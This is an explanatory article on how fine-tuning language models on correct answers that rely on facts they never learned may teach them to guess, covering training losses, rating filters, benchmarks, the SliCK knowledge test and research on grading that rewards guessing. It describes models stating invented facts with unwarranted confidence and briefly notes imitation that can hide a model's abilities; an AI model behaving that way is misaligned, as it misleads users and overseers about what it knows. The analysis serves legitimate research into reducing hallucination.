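# Fine-tuning on highly rated answers that contain facts the model does not know

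## Fine-tuning on demonstrations and how the demonstrations are scored

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers turn a general text predictor into an assistant by training it to reproduce example answers. They want these answers to be correct, clear and complete, and often have a person or another model rate each one before training. But a correct answer can rely on facts that the model being trained never learned. Experiments since 2024 have linked training on such answers to false statements by the model afterwards, though researchers disagree about why.

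Consider a question about an obscure person, "Who was Agnes Thorvald?", with this answer: "Agnes Thorvald (1868–1941) was a Norwegian botanist. Born in Tromsø, she published a catalogue of the mosses of Svalbard in 1907." Thorvald is fictional, but suppose every detail is true and any grader would give the answer full marks.

Two developers fine-tune different models on this pair, with the same grade. One model, the informed student, can already produce these facts on request because its pretraining text mentioned Thorvald often enough. The other, the uninformed student, had no mention of Thorvald in its pretraining text. Fine-tuning gives the informed student practice in presenting facts it already stores. The uninformed student is instead trained to state Tromsø and 1868 confidently with no basis for either, which on one influential account is practice in guessing.

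### Imitation and its loss

Before fine-tuning, a developer pretrains a network on a very large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. In the process, the network's parameters come to store many facts. The resulting network, called a base model, can continue a text in almost any style, but it doesn't reliably answer questions. Given only a question, it may well produce more questions instead of an answer.

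*Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) describes supervised fine-tuning (SFT) as training a base model to imitate target responses. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) calls it behaviour cloning, an older term from robotics and reinforcement learning for copying an expert's recorded actions. In SFT, the expert is usually a human annotator or another language model (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024, *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*), so the answers may well contain information the model did not learn in pretraining.

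Becker and colleagues observe that a factual example trains a model on both how to answer and which facts to state. In the Thorvald answer, the format is a pair of dates in brackets, then a nationality and an occupation, then one notable work. The facts include 1868, Tromsø and 1907. A developer may care only about the format, but the training procedure cannot separate it from the facts.

The reason lies in the loss, the quantity that training pushes down. Write x for the prompt and y_1, …, y_n for the tokens of the target answer. The student gives each token a probability that depends on the prompt and on the answer's earlier tokens, and the probability of the whole answer is the product of these. SFT minimises the average negative logarithm:

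L(x, y) = −(1/n) × ( log p(y_1 | x) + log p(y_2 | x, y_1) + … + log p(y_n | x, y_1, …, y_{n−1}) )

This is the pretraining loss, except that only the answer's tokens count and the prompt serves as context (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, 2026). Some versions don't divide by n, which gives long answers more influence.

In a made-up example where the birth year is a single token, the informed student gives "1868" a probability of 0.6 and the uninformed student gives it 0.002. Their losses on that token are about 0.5 and 6.2. The push on the token's score is one minus its probability, so it is 0.4 for the informed student and 0.998 for the uninformed one. Both students have little to learn from "was a", and even the uninformed one might get "Norwegian" from the surname. The strongest push on the uninformed student therefore falls on the details it cannot work out. However, a high loss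 alone does not identify an unknown fact, because unusual phrasing also produces one.

### Turning a rating into a weight

A training set holds many examples, and a developer who trusts some more than others can weight them:

Total loss = w_1 L(x_1, y_1) + w_2 L(x_2, y_2) + … + w_N L(x_N, y_N)

Each weight w_i comes from a quality score for example i. With all weights equal to 1, this is ordinary SFT. Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025), in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, derive the same expression from reinforcement learning, where a reward measures how good an answer is. They drop the answers with negative rewards and multiply the log-probability of each remaining answer by its reward. This reduces to ordinary SFT when every reward is 1 and the data stay fixed. Qin and Springenberg (2025) make the same connection in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*.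 The weight applies to a whole answer, so halving it for the Thorvald example halves the push on both "1868" and "was" for both students.

Keeping only the top-rated examples means giving each example a weight of either 0 or 1. In an early instance, *AlpaGasus*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) used ChatGPT to rate the accuracy of the answers in Alpaca, a set of 52,002 instructions with answers written by OpenAI's text-davinci-003 model. They fine-tuned LLaMA, Meta's base model, on the 9,229 examples rated at least 4.5 on a scale from 0 to 5, giving the other 42,773 a weight of 0.

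GPT-4, acting as judge, rated the model trained on the smaller, filtered set above the one trained on all of Alpaca, on each of four test sets. Three human raters compared the larger versions of the two models on 160 prompts, and by majority vote the filtered model won 63, lost 33 and tied 64. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, the filtered models scored slightly lower than those trained on all of Alpaca (38.8 against 40.9 per cent for the smaller size, 46.1 against 47.9 for the larger), but higher than models trained on 9,000 random examples.

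### Who assigns the scores

Scores come from people, reward models, or general-purpose language models acting as judges. A reward model is a network that reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number, usually after training on human judgements. In *Aligning Large Language Models to Follow Instructions and Hallucinate Less*, Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on 3,751 Alpaca pairs revised by language experts, using the extent of the revisions as the measure of quality. Reward-model scores have no natural unit. *Fixing It in Post* (2025) reports scores as low as −12 for creative writing and advice in one public SFT set, and suggests a cut-off at 0 or 1 for a cleaner subset.

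Language-model judges work from a written rubric, and the rubrics overlap a good deal:

- For *LuxIT* (2025), a Luxembourgish training set, GPT-5-mini marked linguistic quality, factual accuracy, adherence to the instruction and helpfulness on a three-point scale. A pair had to reach 2 on all of them to stay in.
- The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes a judge that scores examples outside the reasoning data for helpfulness and safety, with a filter that removes the low scorers.
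- In *Reclaiming Low-Quality Instruction Data with Rule-Guided LLM Reconstruction* (2025), GPT-4o-mini rates rarity, complexity and informativeness along with an overall mark. A rubric of that kind might even favour an answer about Agnes Thorvald.

Different scorers often disagree. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of its Llama 3 models, describes using both a reward model, whose top quarter of scores counted as high quality, and Llama itself, which rated accuracy, instruction following and tone. The two often disagreed. Judges also miss flaws. *DKL* (2026) describes a filter for test questions drawn from books that kept a pair only if a judge gave it a perfect 10 for accuracy, relevance, clarity and usefulness. The filter removed about 71 per cent of the pairs that human annotators had found ill-formed, so more than a quarter of them passed.

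"Quality" has no settled definition. Necula, Gvadzabia and Serrano (2026), in *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning*, call the notion murky and propose to define it by results. Under their definition, a metric tracks quality if training on the examples it scores highly produces a model that predicts held-out answers better and gets higher scores from a judge. They compared four simple metrics on two base models and two datasets. The most dependable was the length of the answer divided by the length of the prompt, which beat a measure of how closely the answer's meaning matched the prompt's. Each run used a single random seed and a tenth of the data, so the ranking is provisional.

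All these scores rate a prompt and an answer without taking the student into account, so the Thorvald answer has the same weight in both training runs. The Llama 3 developers dealt with knowledge separately, on the principle that post-training should make a model "know what it knows" rather than try to add facts.

### Two senses of hallucination

Researchers in this area use the word "hallucination" in two ways. Becker and colleagues use it broadly, for a generated claim that contradicts real-world facts. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, use it more narrowly, for a wrong answer to a question that the model answered correctly before fine-tuning. Gekhman and colleagues are close to the narrow sense, since they ask about errors relative to what the model already knew, but they measure these mainly by proxy, using accuracy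 on a whole set of unseen test questions.

If the uninformed student, after fine-tuning, makes up a birthplace for another botanist it has never encountered, that is a hallucination only in the broad sense, because the model never knew the right answer. If the informed student correctly placed a painter in Oslo before fine-tuning but now places the painter in Bergen, the error is a hallucination in both senses. The narrow count starts at zero by definition and excludes errors about facts the model never knew, so a training method could bring it back to zero while the model still invents botanists' birthplaces as often as before.

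### Benchmarks and datasets

In closed-book question answering, the model answers short factual questions without a document to consult. Gekhman and colleagues use questions such as "Where is Paris located?" from EntityQuestions, a collection built from the Wikidata database, and count an answer as correct only if it exactly matches the reference answer. This makes scoring simple, but real assistants mostly write longer answers.

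FActScore scores longer answers by splitting each one into small claims, checking each claim against a source of evidence and reporting the percentage that the evidence supports. The usual task is to write biographies of 500 people who have Wikipedia pages. A refusal contains no claims, so each study must decide how to score it, and Becker and colleagues count it as fully correct. Under that rule, a model that refused all 500 biographies would score 100. A model that got half its claims right in every biography it wrote would score 50 if it wrote all 500, but 75 if it refused 250 of them. Becker and colleagues therefore also report the supported share, which is the percentage of claims supported when refusals are excluded.

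WildHalu applies the same kind of check to a wider range of entities, from computing and finance to culture and geography. Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Helpfulness-Truthfulness Trade-Off with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning*, describe its entities as absent from Wikipedia, but Becker and colleagues, citing the benchmark's creators, say about half are absent. LongFact consists of prompts for detailed descriptions of objects and concepts, often more than a thousand tokens long, which Si and colleagues also score with the FActScore procedure.

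MT-Bench and AlpacaEval score answers by a judge model's preferences. MT-Bench has 80 questions, ranging from role-play to mathematics, and GPT-4 marks each reply out of ten. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge model prefers the tested model's answer to a reference model's. *RLSR* (2025) reports an AlpacaEval win rate of 21.01 per cent for plain SFT and 26.34 per cent for its own method. Neither benchmark involves looking up evidence for individual claims. Wu and colleagues adapt the MT-Bench prompt to measure helpfulness and tell the judge to disregard truthfulness, so that they can score the two separately.

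Two more training sets recur alongside Alpaca. OASST1 consists of conversations that volunteers wrote and rated for the Open Assistant project. Becker and colleagues train on the opening turns of its English part, which gives 3,468 examples. LIMA is a set of about 1,000 carefully chosen examples, famous for producing a competitive assistant from so little data. One LIMA answer cites a 2009 paper by Klämbt to support a statement about the migration of glial cells in the brain. Wu and colleagues judge that reference probably too niche for a model to have learned in pretraining. If so, it would be unknown to Llama-3.1-8B, the student in their experiments, much as Thorvald's birth year is unknown to the uninformed student.

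## Why imitating a better-informed writer teaches guessing

Whoever wrote the LIMA answer about glial cells could look up Klämbt's paper before citing it, but a model trained on that answer has to produce the citation from the prompt alone. Before the controlled experiments of 2024, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues suggested in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) that developers might want to keep new knowledge out of fine-tuning altogether, because including it would train the model to guess. They credited the idea to John Schulman, Leo Gao and Yoav Goldberg.

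### Acting on information the student lacks

Gao's version, from 2021, is the most general. It covers any behaviour a model copies from an expert, including answers to questions. The expert chooses an action x in the light of some information h. The student sees the same prompt but not h. If the student is to produce each action as often as the expert does, the best it can do is average over what h might have been:

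P(x) = Σ_h P(x | h) P(h)

Here P(h) is the probability the student gives to each possible h, and P(x | h) is the probability that an expert who knows h would do x. Sampling from this average is equivalent to drawing one h at random from P(h), then acting exactly as an expert who had observed that h would. Nothing in the resulting action shows that h was drawn at random.

For Agnes Thorvald, h is the birthplace and x is the sentence about it. An expert who knows that Thorvald was born in Tromsø writes "Born in Tromsø", and one who knew it was Bergen would write "Born in Bergen". Neither would write "Born perhaps in Tromsø", so the average of these experts contains no hedged sentences. An uninformed student that copies this average perfectly therefore picks a town and states it without hedging.

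Suppose the expert's confident statements of birthplaces, such as "Born in Bergen", were always true. The student copies the wording, but can only narrow the birthplace of an unfamiliar botanist to 20 equally likely towns. Asked about 100 such botanists, it gets about 5 birthplaces right and 95 wrong, and states them all with the same confidence. If we add 100 botanists whose birthplaces it knows, it gets about 105 of the 200 right, but a reader can't tell from the wording which answers are guesses.

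The student is well calibrated in the statistical sense, because it gives each town a probability of 0.05 and each town is right 5 per cent of the time. But the wording of its answers is overconfident, which becomes clear when someone asks the same question repeatedly. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. On three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn.

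Gao also pointed out that the model gives no warning when this happens. A developer can try to put everything the expert knew into the prompt, but if one item is missing, the model silently guesses it. The gap can also be in skill. An expert who is quick at mental arithmetic seldom uses a calculator, and a student that copies this habit will use one too seldom, even though both saw the same sum. When the student knows more than the expert, it can learn to ask questions it doesn't need to ask. Gao thought this less dangerous, though it can hide what a model is able to do.

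### Known and unknown answers

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, applied the argument to factual questions in a public lecture at Berkeley on 19 April 2023 (date from Berkeley News, *ChatGPT developer John Schulman on making AI more truthful*). According to a summary by The Decoder, an AI news site, he described a language model as containing a kind of knowledge graph, a web of facts from its training text. In this view, fine-tuning teaches the model a function that operates on the graph and outputs tokens.

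Schulman's first example was the question "What is the genre of Star Wars?" with the answer "Sci-Fi". If the graph already contains the genre, the pair adds no information, and the model learns to output the answer it has stored. The second example asked for the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo, with the answer "Solo". If the film is missing from the graph, the model can't look up the title, so it learns to answer even when it has no answer stored.

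The people who write fine-tuning data usually don't know which facts the model knows, and Schulman saw the same problem when another model writes the data. A small model trained on ChatGPT's output, in the manner of Alpaca, would learn to follow instructions, but Schulman predicted that it would also learn to hallucinate more often because it knows less than ChatGPT.

Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, a post from the same month, restated Schulman's argument and marked out where it applies. It concerns only "knowledge-seeking" prompts, where the answer has to come from what the model has stored. Summaries and translations are outside it, since their content is in the prompt, and so is fiction. For knowledge-seeking prompts, Goldberg distinguished two cases:

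- **The model knows the answer.** Training strengthens the link between the question and a stored fact, and the model will, with luck, take similar steps on similar questions.
- **The model does not know the answer.** Training pushes it to produce the answer regardless. It may memorise this one pair, which does no harm but helps little, because the developer wants behaviour that carries over to new questions. Or it may generalise, and what generalises is making things up.

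So the harm in the second case comes from training that works as intended. Suppose a student might pick up one of two rules: state a detail only when it is stored, or state the likeliest detail, however weak the support for it. On known facts the rules agree, because the likeliest detail is the stored one, so training on those facts gives no reason to prefer either. In the Thorvald example, the first rule predicts no town, while the second gives Tromsø a one-in-twenty chance and therefore has a lower loss. Each unknown fact in the training set thus pushes the student slightly towards the second rule. A real network need not contain anything as tidy as either rule, but unknown facts could teach it to guess in this way, while known facts would not.

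### Why abstention does not appear by itself

It might seem that a student with no idea of the answer would drift towards "I don't know". The loss pushes the other way. Suppose the student gives a probability a to abstaining and spreads the rest evenly over the 20 towns. If every target answer names a town, the loss on the first word that commits to one is

−log((1 − a)/20) = log 20 − log(1 − a)

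The loss is about 3.0 when a, the probability of abstaining, is 0. It rises to 3.7 when a is 0.5 and 5.3 when a is 0.9. Any probability of abstaining increases the loss, so training pushes a towards zero. The student would still be wrong 95 times in 100, but the loss has no separate penalty for false statements.

Adding abstentions to the training data changes how often the student abstains, but does not necessarily make it abstain on the right questions. If a share q of the target answers to such questions say "I don't know", and nothing in the prompt or in the student's own knowledge predicts which ones, the student minimises its loss by abstaining at the rate a = q. With q at 10 per cent, it declines one question in ten, more or less at random, and names a town in the other nine. Using a stronger model to write the target answers adds another problem, because the abstentions then depend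 on what that model didn't know rather than on what the student doesn't know. Goldberg expected a student copying GPT's answers to make up facts that only GPT knew, and perhaps to decline questions that only the student could have answered.

Schulman thought that models could estimate whether they know an answer, at least for simple questions. To learn to abstain when they don't, they need examples that pair abstention with questions they can't answer. A writer who cannot see what the model knows has no way to produce such a set. Schulman and Goldberg both turned to reinforcement learning to teach models when to abstain. Imitation can still teach a model to refuse. Gudibande and colleagues found that models trained on ChatGPT's output wrote less toxic text, and attributed this to the models learning to decline as ChatGPT does.

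### When a guess pays

Reinforcement learning scores the answer that the student itself produces, so it can treat a wrong answer and an abstention differently. Let a correct answer earn 1 point, a wrong answer lose c points and an abstention score 0. A student whose answer has probability p of being right can expect

p − (1 − p)c

from giving it. This is above zero only when p is greater than c/(1 + c). The table applies the rule to the birthplace guess, where p is 0.05.

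| Penalty c for a wrong answer | Confidence needed before answering pays | Expected score of the birthplace guess |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | above 0 | +0.05 |
| 1 | above 0.50 | −0.90 |
| 3 | above 0.75 | −2.80 |
| 9 | above 0.90 | −8.50 |

Even a small penalty discourages this guess, since it is worth making only if c is below 1/19, or about 0.05. With no penalty, every guess is worth making, however unlikely it is to be right.

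That last case describes most tests of language models. Kalai and colleagues prove that if a grader gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for everything else, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer. They looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade this way and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point rubric under which an honest abstention may still score below a partly invented answer. Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the question itself and to deduct t/(1 − t) points for an error, which is the same rule with c written in terms of t. (Their 2025 paper gives the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, but the formula gives 3.)

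Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, give an example of a less reliable model scoring higher on accuracy. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answers almost all the questions and gets more than three quarters of them wrong. GPT-5-mini abstains often and makes far fewer errors, but scores slightly lower on accuracy. They also tested a safeguard on four frontier models, having each model answer twice and abstain if it judged the two answers inconsistent. The safeguard reduced errors in all four but also reduced accuracy, so a developer choosing by accuracy would reject it.

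Copying a better-informed writer could start a habit of guessing, and accuracy-based grading would then give developers a reason to keep the models that guess. The evidence for the role of grading has a gap, however. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* names both missing knowledge and the reward for answering as causes but does not separate the two empirically, as *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out.

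### Could the student simply store the fact?

Some readers of Goldberg's post objected that fine-tuning can teach the model the missing facts. One commenter, KastanDay, thought the argument might hold when a developer adjusts only the last few layers of a network and leaves the stored facts alone. But KastanDay reasoned that training all the weights can update the facts too, which makes it much like pretraining, and assumed that pretraining does not teach a model to lie. Another commenter, rama100, added that training on the "Solo" pair makes the model more likely to answer "Solo" when asked again, which is what the developer wanted.

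They are right about the trained pair, and Goldberg had already accepted that memorising it does no harm. The dispute is about how the model answers questions it wasn't trained on. A third commenter, disperaller, gave the example of a model fine-tuned on the populations of some countries. Even if it stores every figure, it still lacks the populations of the countries left out, and it has now been trained to answer such questions with a number.

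Two arguments weaken the assumption about pretraining. Kalai and colleagues show that a base model trained on error-free text will still produce errors if its probabilities are well calibrated. For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, they show that the error rate is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20 per cent of birthdays appear exactly once, the base model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. Gao's argument leads to the same expectation, because most pretraining text was also written by people who knew things that a reader could not work out from the preceding words.

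If a base model already guesses, fine-tuning on unknown facts cannot be what starts the guessing. The argument then supports only a comparative claim, that a student trained on unknown facts will guess more than one trained on known facts in the same format. It doesn't estimate how much more. The student could memorize most of the new facts and become only slightly more inclined to answer when it doesn't know, or it could memorize few of them and become much more inclined to do so. The balance might well depend on how long training lasts.

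### The InstructGPT objection

The commenter eminorhan cited a chart from the paper on InstructGPT, OpenAI's predecessor to ChatGPT. In it, models hallucinated less after SFT than the base models did, and less than models that had gone on to reinforcement learning. This seems to be the opposite of what Schulman and Goldberg said.

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) made InstructGPT from GPT-3. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations by hired labellers, trained a reward model on the labellers' rankings of model outputs, and then used the reward model for reinforcement learning with an algorithm called PPO. In the chart, "hallucinate" means making up information on closed-domain tasks such as summarisation, where everything in the output should come from the input. GPT-3 did this 41 per cent of the time and InstructGPT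 21 per cent.

A model that adds an invented figure to a summary has departed from the source text rather than failed to recall a fact. Goldberg had excluded such tasks from the argument, so the chart can neither confirm nor refute it. The chart also pools models of three sizes. Another commenter, tomatopuree, checked the separate results in the appendix and reported that SFT did better than the final InstructGPT model only at the largest size, and by a small margin.

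The same paper includes a more relevant test, TruthfulQA, which has 817 short questions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack, and supplies no source text. Specially trained models judge whether each answer is true and whether it is informative. These are the results for the largest models, which have 175 billion parameters, with a plain question-and-answer prompt:

| Model | True answers | True and informative answers |
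|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (base model) | 28.4% | 25.1% |
| After SFT | 51.5% | 27.1% |
| After PPO | 75.5% | 75.2% |
| After PPO mixed with pretraining text (InstructGPT) | 71.2% | 68.9% |

SFT nearly doubled the share of true answers, but almost all of the gain came from true but uninformative answers, which rose from about 3 per cent to about 24 per cent. The fine-tuned model gave fewer untrue answers than the base model, which counts against any blanket claim that SFT makes models assert more falsehoods. The result doesn't test the comparative claim, because Ouyang and colleagues did not sort their roughly 13,000 training prompts by what GPT-3 knew. If the labellers' demonstrations included some non-committal replies, the fine-tuned model would have copied those as well.

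TruthfulQA is an imperfect test of the argument. Many of its questions invite a popular misconception, and its creators chose some of them because GPT-3 got them wrong. A false answer may therefore be a myth the model learned in pretraining rather than a guess. Goldberg would have predicted the large rise after PPO, but it may also partly reflect fewer repeated myths.

### An early test: copying ChatGPT

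Within weeks of Schulman's lecture, Gudibande and colleagues came close to testing his prediction about small models. They fine-tuned GPT-2 and two sizes of LLaMA on ChatGPT conversations that people had posted online and on a public collection of ChatGPT's answers. On 255 prompts, crowd workers rated about 70 per cent of the imitation models' outputs as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

After fine-tuning, accuracy on Natural Questions, a benchmark of factual questions about Wikipedia topics, fell from 17 to 10 per cent for the LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters and from 20 to 15 per cent for the one with 13 billion. ChatGPT scored 31 per cent. The style of the answers, however, moved very close to ChatGPT's. GPT-4 judged 57 per cent of the base model's outputs to have an authoritative tone, and 98 or 99 per cent after fine-tuning. In one example, ChatGPT and an imitation model both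 explain how two reinforcement learning methods differ. Both answers give an overview and then a list of differences, but ChatGPT's is mostly correct and the imitation model's is wrong throughout.

These are the symptoms Schulman described, but the study does not isolate the cause. Gudibande and colleagues attribute the fall in accuracy to a mismatch between conversational training data and the benchmarks. Natural Questions also counts only exact matches, which disadvantages chatty answers. Counting correct answers also cannot show whether a model has started to guess, because false answers and abstentions both score zero.

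In a second experiment, Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT write about 6,000 short question-and-answer pairs in the style of Natural Questions and trained on those instead. Accuracy rose to 22 per cent for the smaller model and 27 for the larger. Learning to guess could have contributed to this rise, because plain accuracy rewards correct guesses and doesn't penalize wrong ones. The result therefore doesn't refute the argument, even though ChatGPT very likely knew some of these facts when LLaMA did not.

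### What would refute the argument

A fair test would fine-tune two copies of the same base model, one on facts it knows and the other on facts it doesn't, with the format, length and number of examples held equal. Both would then answer questions about people and places that neither has encountered, with false answers and abstentions counted separately. If the second model had learned its new facts and still gave no more false answers than the first, the argument that imitation teaches guessing would be wrong, at least for that model and kind of data. High accuracy on the training examples would not be enough to refute it, since memorisation alone would produce that.

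The test also requires that the known-facts student sometimes abstain. If it answers every question, as it may when the target answers include no abstentions, both students guess at the maximum rate and the test cannot detect a difference.

Controlled studies have since found that training on unknown facts increases hallucination in both short and longer answers, as Becker and colleagues summarise. This doesn't establish that the student has learned to guess, because storing new facts might instead damage old ones. If the student is learning to answer regardless of what it knows, it should matter little whether an unknown place has a name like "Bergadena" or a random code, since both require an answer without knowledge. But Kaplan and colleagues found that name-like entities caused substantial forgetting and random codes almost none. That is strong evidence against guessing as the main cause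 of errors on questions the model used to answer correctly. However, their measure leaves out questions the model could never answer, which were the main worry of Gao, Schulman and Goldberg.

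## Testing whether a model knows a short answer

A researcher has to sort facts into those a base model knows and those it doesn't before fine-tuning one copy of the model on each set. No list of the model's stored facts exists, so researchers usually ask the model each question many times and compare its answers with a reference. Gekhman and colleagues built their 2024 experiments on a test of this kind, which they call SliCK (Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge). Later studies have reused it, sometimes in a form that takes less compute.

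### How SliCK works

SliCK needs a question with one short reference answer, such as "What kind of work does Ron Konopka do?" with the answer "geneticist". The prompt begins with four answered questions of the same type, in this case about other people's occupations, to show the base model that it should reply with an answer. Because the choice of examples also affects the model's answer, Gekhman and colleagues use ten prompts, each with a different random set of four examples.

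The model answers each question 170 times, 17 times for each of ten prompts. For each prompt, one answer is greedy, meaning the model takes the most probable token at every step. The other 16 are random samples at a temperature of 0.5, which favours likely tokens by squaring each token's probability and rescaling the results to add up to 1.

P_Correct is the share of answers that exactly match the reference. It is calculated separately for the 10 greedy answers and the 160 sampled answers, and the two shares determine the category. The examples and percentages below are for PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized base model from Google, on 81,700 training questions from EntityQuestions.

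| Category | Greedy answers | Sampled answers | Example | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | always correct | any | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | sometimes correct | any | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda; the model sometimes answers Belmopan) | 25% |
| WeaklyKnown | never correct | correct at least once | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (journalist; the model also answers actor, film director and musician) | 17% |
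| Unknown | never correct | never correct | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County; the model answers Louisiana, Texas and others) | 34% |

SliCK treats the first three categories as known, so a fact counts as known if even one of the model's 170 answers is correct. Gekhman and colleagues reason that a model that sometimes gives the right answer must have some association with the fact.

Exact matching marks some correct answers as wrong. When Gekhman and colleagues checked 100 answers that had failed to match, 90 were wrong, 6 were paraphrases of the reference, and 4 were right but more or less specific than it. These errors probably cluster on particular facts, because a model that always words an answer differently from the reference will fail all 170 times, and the fact will count as Unknown.

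### Checking the categories

Nobody has an independent record of what PaLM 2-S knows, so Gekhman and colleagues checked the categories against the model's later behaviour. They fine-tuned it on five training sets that differed in composition, and tested each version after a short and a long run. The test questions shared no subjects or answers with the training data. If the model really did not know a fact before fine-tuning, it should still have been unable to state it afterwards.

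Accuracy on Unknown test questions never exceeded 3.2 per cent, and accuracy on the other categories followed the expected order. After the short runs, which ended when accuracy on a separate development set peaked, the models correctly answered 95 to 99 per cent of HighlyKnown questions, 53 to 70 per cent of MaybeKnown and 7 to 14 per cent of WeaklyKnown. On this measure, WeaklyKnown facts are much closer to Unknown than to MaybeKnown, even though SliCK classifies them as known.

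This is good evidence that the model cannot produce the Unknown facts, but weaker evidence that the facts are missing from its parameters, since the result would be the same if a fact were stored but the model could not retrieve it.

Using ten prompts also made the Unknown category more accurate. With fewer prompts, the fine-tuned model correctly answered more of the questions labelled Unknown, so the category must have contained more facts that the model could produce.

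The P(True) test takes much less computation because it needs only one run per fact. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, gave a model a question and a proposed answer, asked whether the answer was true or false, and recorded the probability the model assigned to "True". They had models check their own answers this way and found that larger models did it better. Gekhman and colleagues instead used the reference answer as the proposed answer, and classed a fact as unknown if P(True) fell below a cut-off.

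Gekhman and colleagues tried every possible cut-off for the P(True) score. When P(True) and SliCK classed the same share of test questions as unknown, the fine-tuned model correctly answered many more of the questions that P(True) classed as unknown. Poor calibration of P(True) can't explain this, because only the order of the scores matters across all cut-offs. But the comparison covers one model, and they call it preliminary.

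Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, from the question alone, whether they would answer it correctly. They call this estimate P(IK), for "I know". Its training target is the share of the model's sampled answers that are correct, much like P_Correct. A trained predictor would let a developer skip most of the sampling, but its probabilities were often badly calibrated on kinds of questions it hadn't been trained on.

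### Missed facts and lucky guesses

SliCK can make two opposite errors. To estimate them, suppose that the samples are independent and that each has probability p of being right. The probability that all 160 are wrong is

(1 − p)^160

If a model produces a fact 1 per cent of the time, the probability that all 160 samples miss it is 0.99^160, or about 0.20, so SliCK would put about one in five such facts in the Unknown category.

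A model may know nothing about the particular person but still narrow the answer down to 50 equally likely options. Its chance of giving the right answer at least once in 160 samples is 1 − 0.98^160, or about 0.96. If it does, the fact counts as WeaklyKnown unless one of its greedy answers is also right.

| Chance of a correct sample (p) | Equivalent pure guess | All 160 samples miss | At least one hit |
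|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1 of 1,000 answers | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| 0.005 | 1 of 200 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 0.01 | 1 of 100 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.02 | 1 of 50 | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| 0.05 | 1 of 20 | 0.0003 | 0.9997 |

A faint memory and a guess with the same p give the same results, so no number of samples can distinguish them. The uninformed student that had narrowed an unfamiliar botanist's birthplace to 20 towns would almost certainly name Tromsø at least once for Agnes Thorvald, and SliCK would then classify her birthplace as known.

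Taking fewer samples reduces lucky guesses but misses more facts. Kaplan and colleagues used 20 runs per question, with three examples in each prompt. If those runs were independent samples, they would miss a fact that the model gives in 1 per cent of samples 82 per cent of the time, while a model guessing among 50 answers would be right at least once only 33 per cent of the time. They avoided most of the lucky guesses by keeping only HighlyKnown and Unknown facts, since a model that is guessing is very unlikely to be right in every run.

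SliCK's low temperature can also make it miss a weakly stored fact that competes with a strong wrong answer, but it doesn't reduce lucky hits when the model guesses evenly. Suppose the answer is a single token, and at a temperature of 1 the model gives a wrong answer a probability of 0.60, the right one 0.05, and 35 others 0.01 each. At 0.5, the right answer's probability falls to about 0.007, and the chance of missing it in 160 samples rises from almost zero to about one in three. If the model instead spreads its probability evenly over 50 answers, each answer has the same probability at both temperatures, so the chance of a lucky hit doesn't change.

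### Why real samples are not independent

The 16 samples from one prompt all follow the same four examples, so examples that steer the model away from the right answer affect all 16. Suppose a fact has a 10 per cent chance of appearing in each sample under one prompt in ten, and no chance under the rest. Its average chance is still 1 per cent, but the probability of missing it in all 160 samples is about 0.43, compared with 0.20 if every prompt gave it a 1 per cent chance. Any variation between prompts raises this probability, so a calculation that treats the samples as independent gives a lower bound for a fact with that average. For the same reason, ten prompts with 16 samples each should find more facts than one prompt with 160.

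p also differs between questions, which matters when applying an average p to a whole dataset. *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) explains the gains from repeated attempts either as a mixture of easy and difficult problems or as a correlation between trials. In both cases, one fixed p with independent draws is too simple.

Models also rarely spread their guesses evenly, because they favour common answers. In the Scott McGrew example, the model's answers are actor, film director, musician and journalist, which could easily be a list of common occupations rather than a sign that it knows anything about McGrew. In *Keep Guessing?*, Yona, Honovich and colleagues (2024) suspected that a small set of common answers inflates the apparent benefit of repeated sampling on many benchmarks. The paper's 2025 abstract, listed under Honovich and Levy, reports that on EntityQuestions, the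 dataset behind SliCK, working through an informed list of likely answers does about as well as repeated sampling or better, with far fewer attempts.

The category counts are consistent with some lucky guessing. For PaLM 2-S, only 364 of 7,890 questions about which country a place is in were Unknown (5 per cent), compared with 4,170 of 7,921 questions about where a person was born (53 per cent). Countries are easier to guess because there are far fewer of them than birthplaces. But the model may also know more about countries, and a place's name is often a clue to its country, so the counts alone aren't enough to tell how much is guesswork.

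A developer could test whether a model knows Scott McGrew's job by asking the same question with invented names. If the model answers "journalist" as often for those names as for McGrew, that answer is no evidence that it knows his job.

### Recognising an answer the model does not produce

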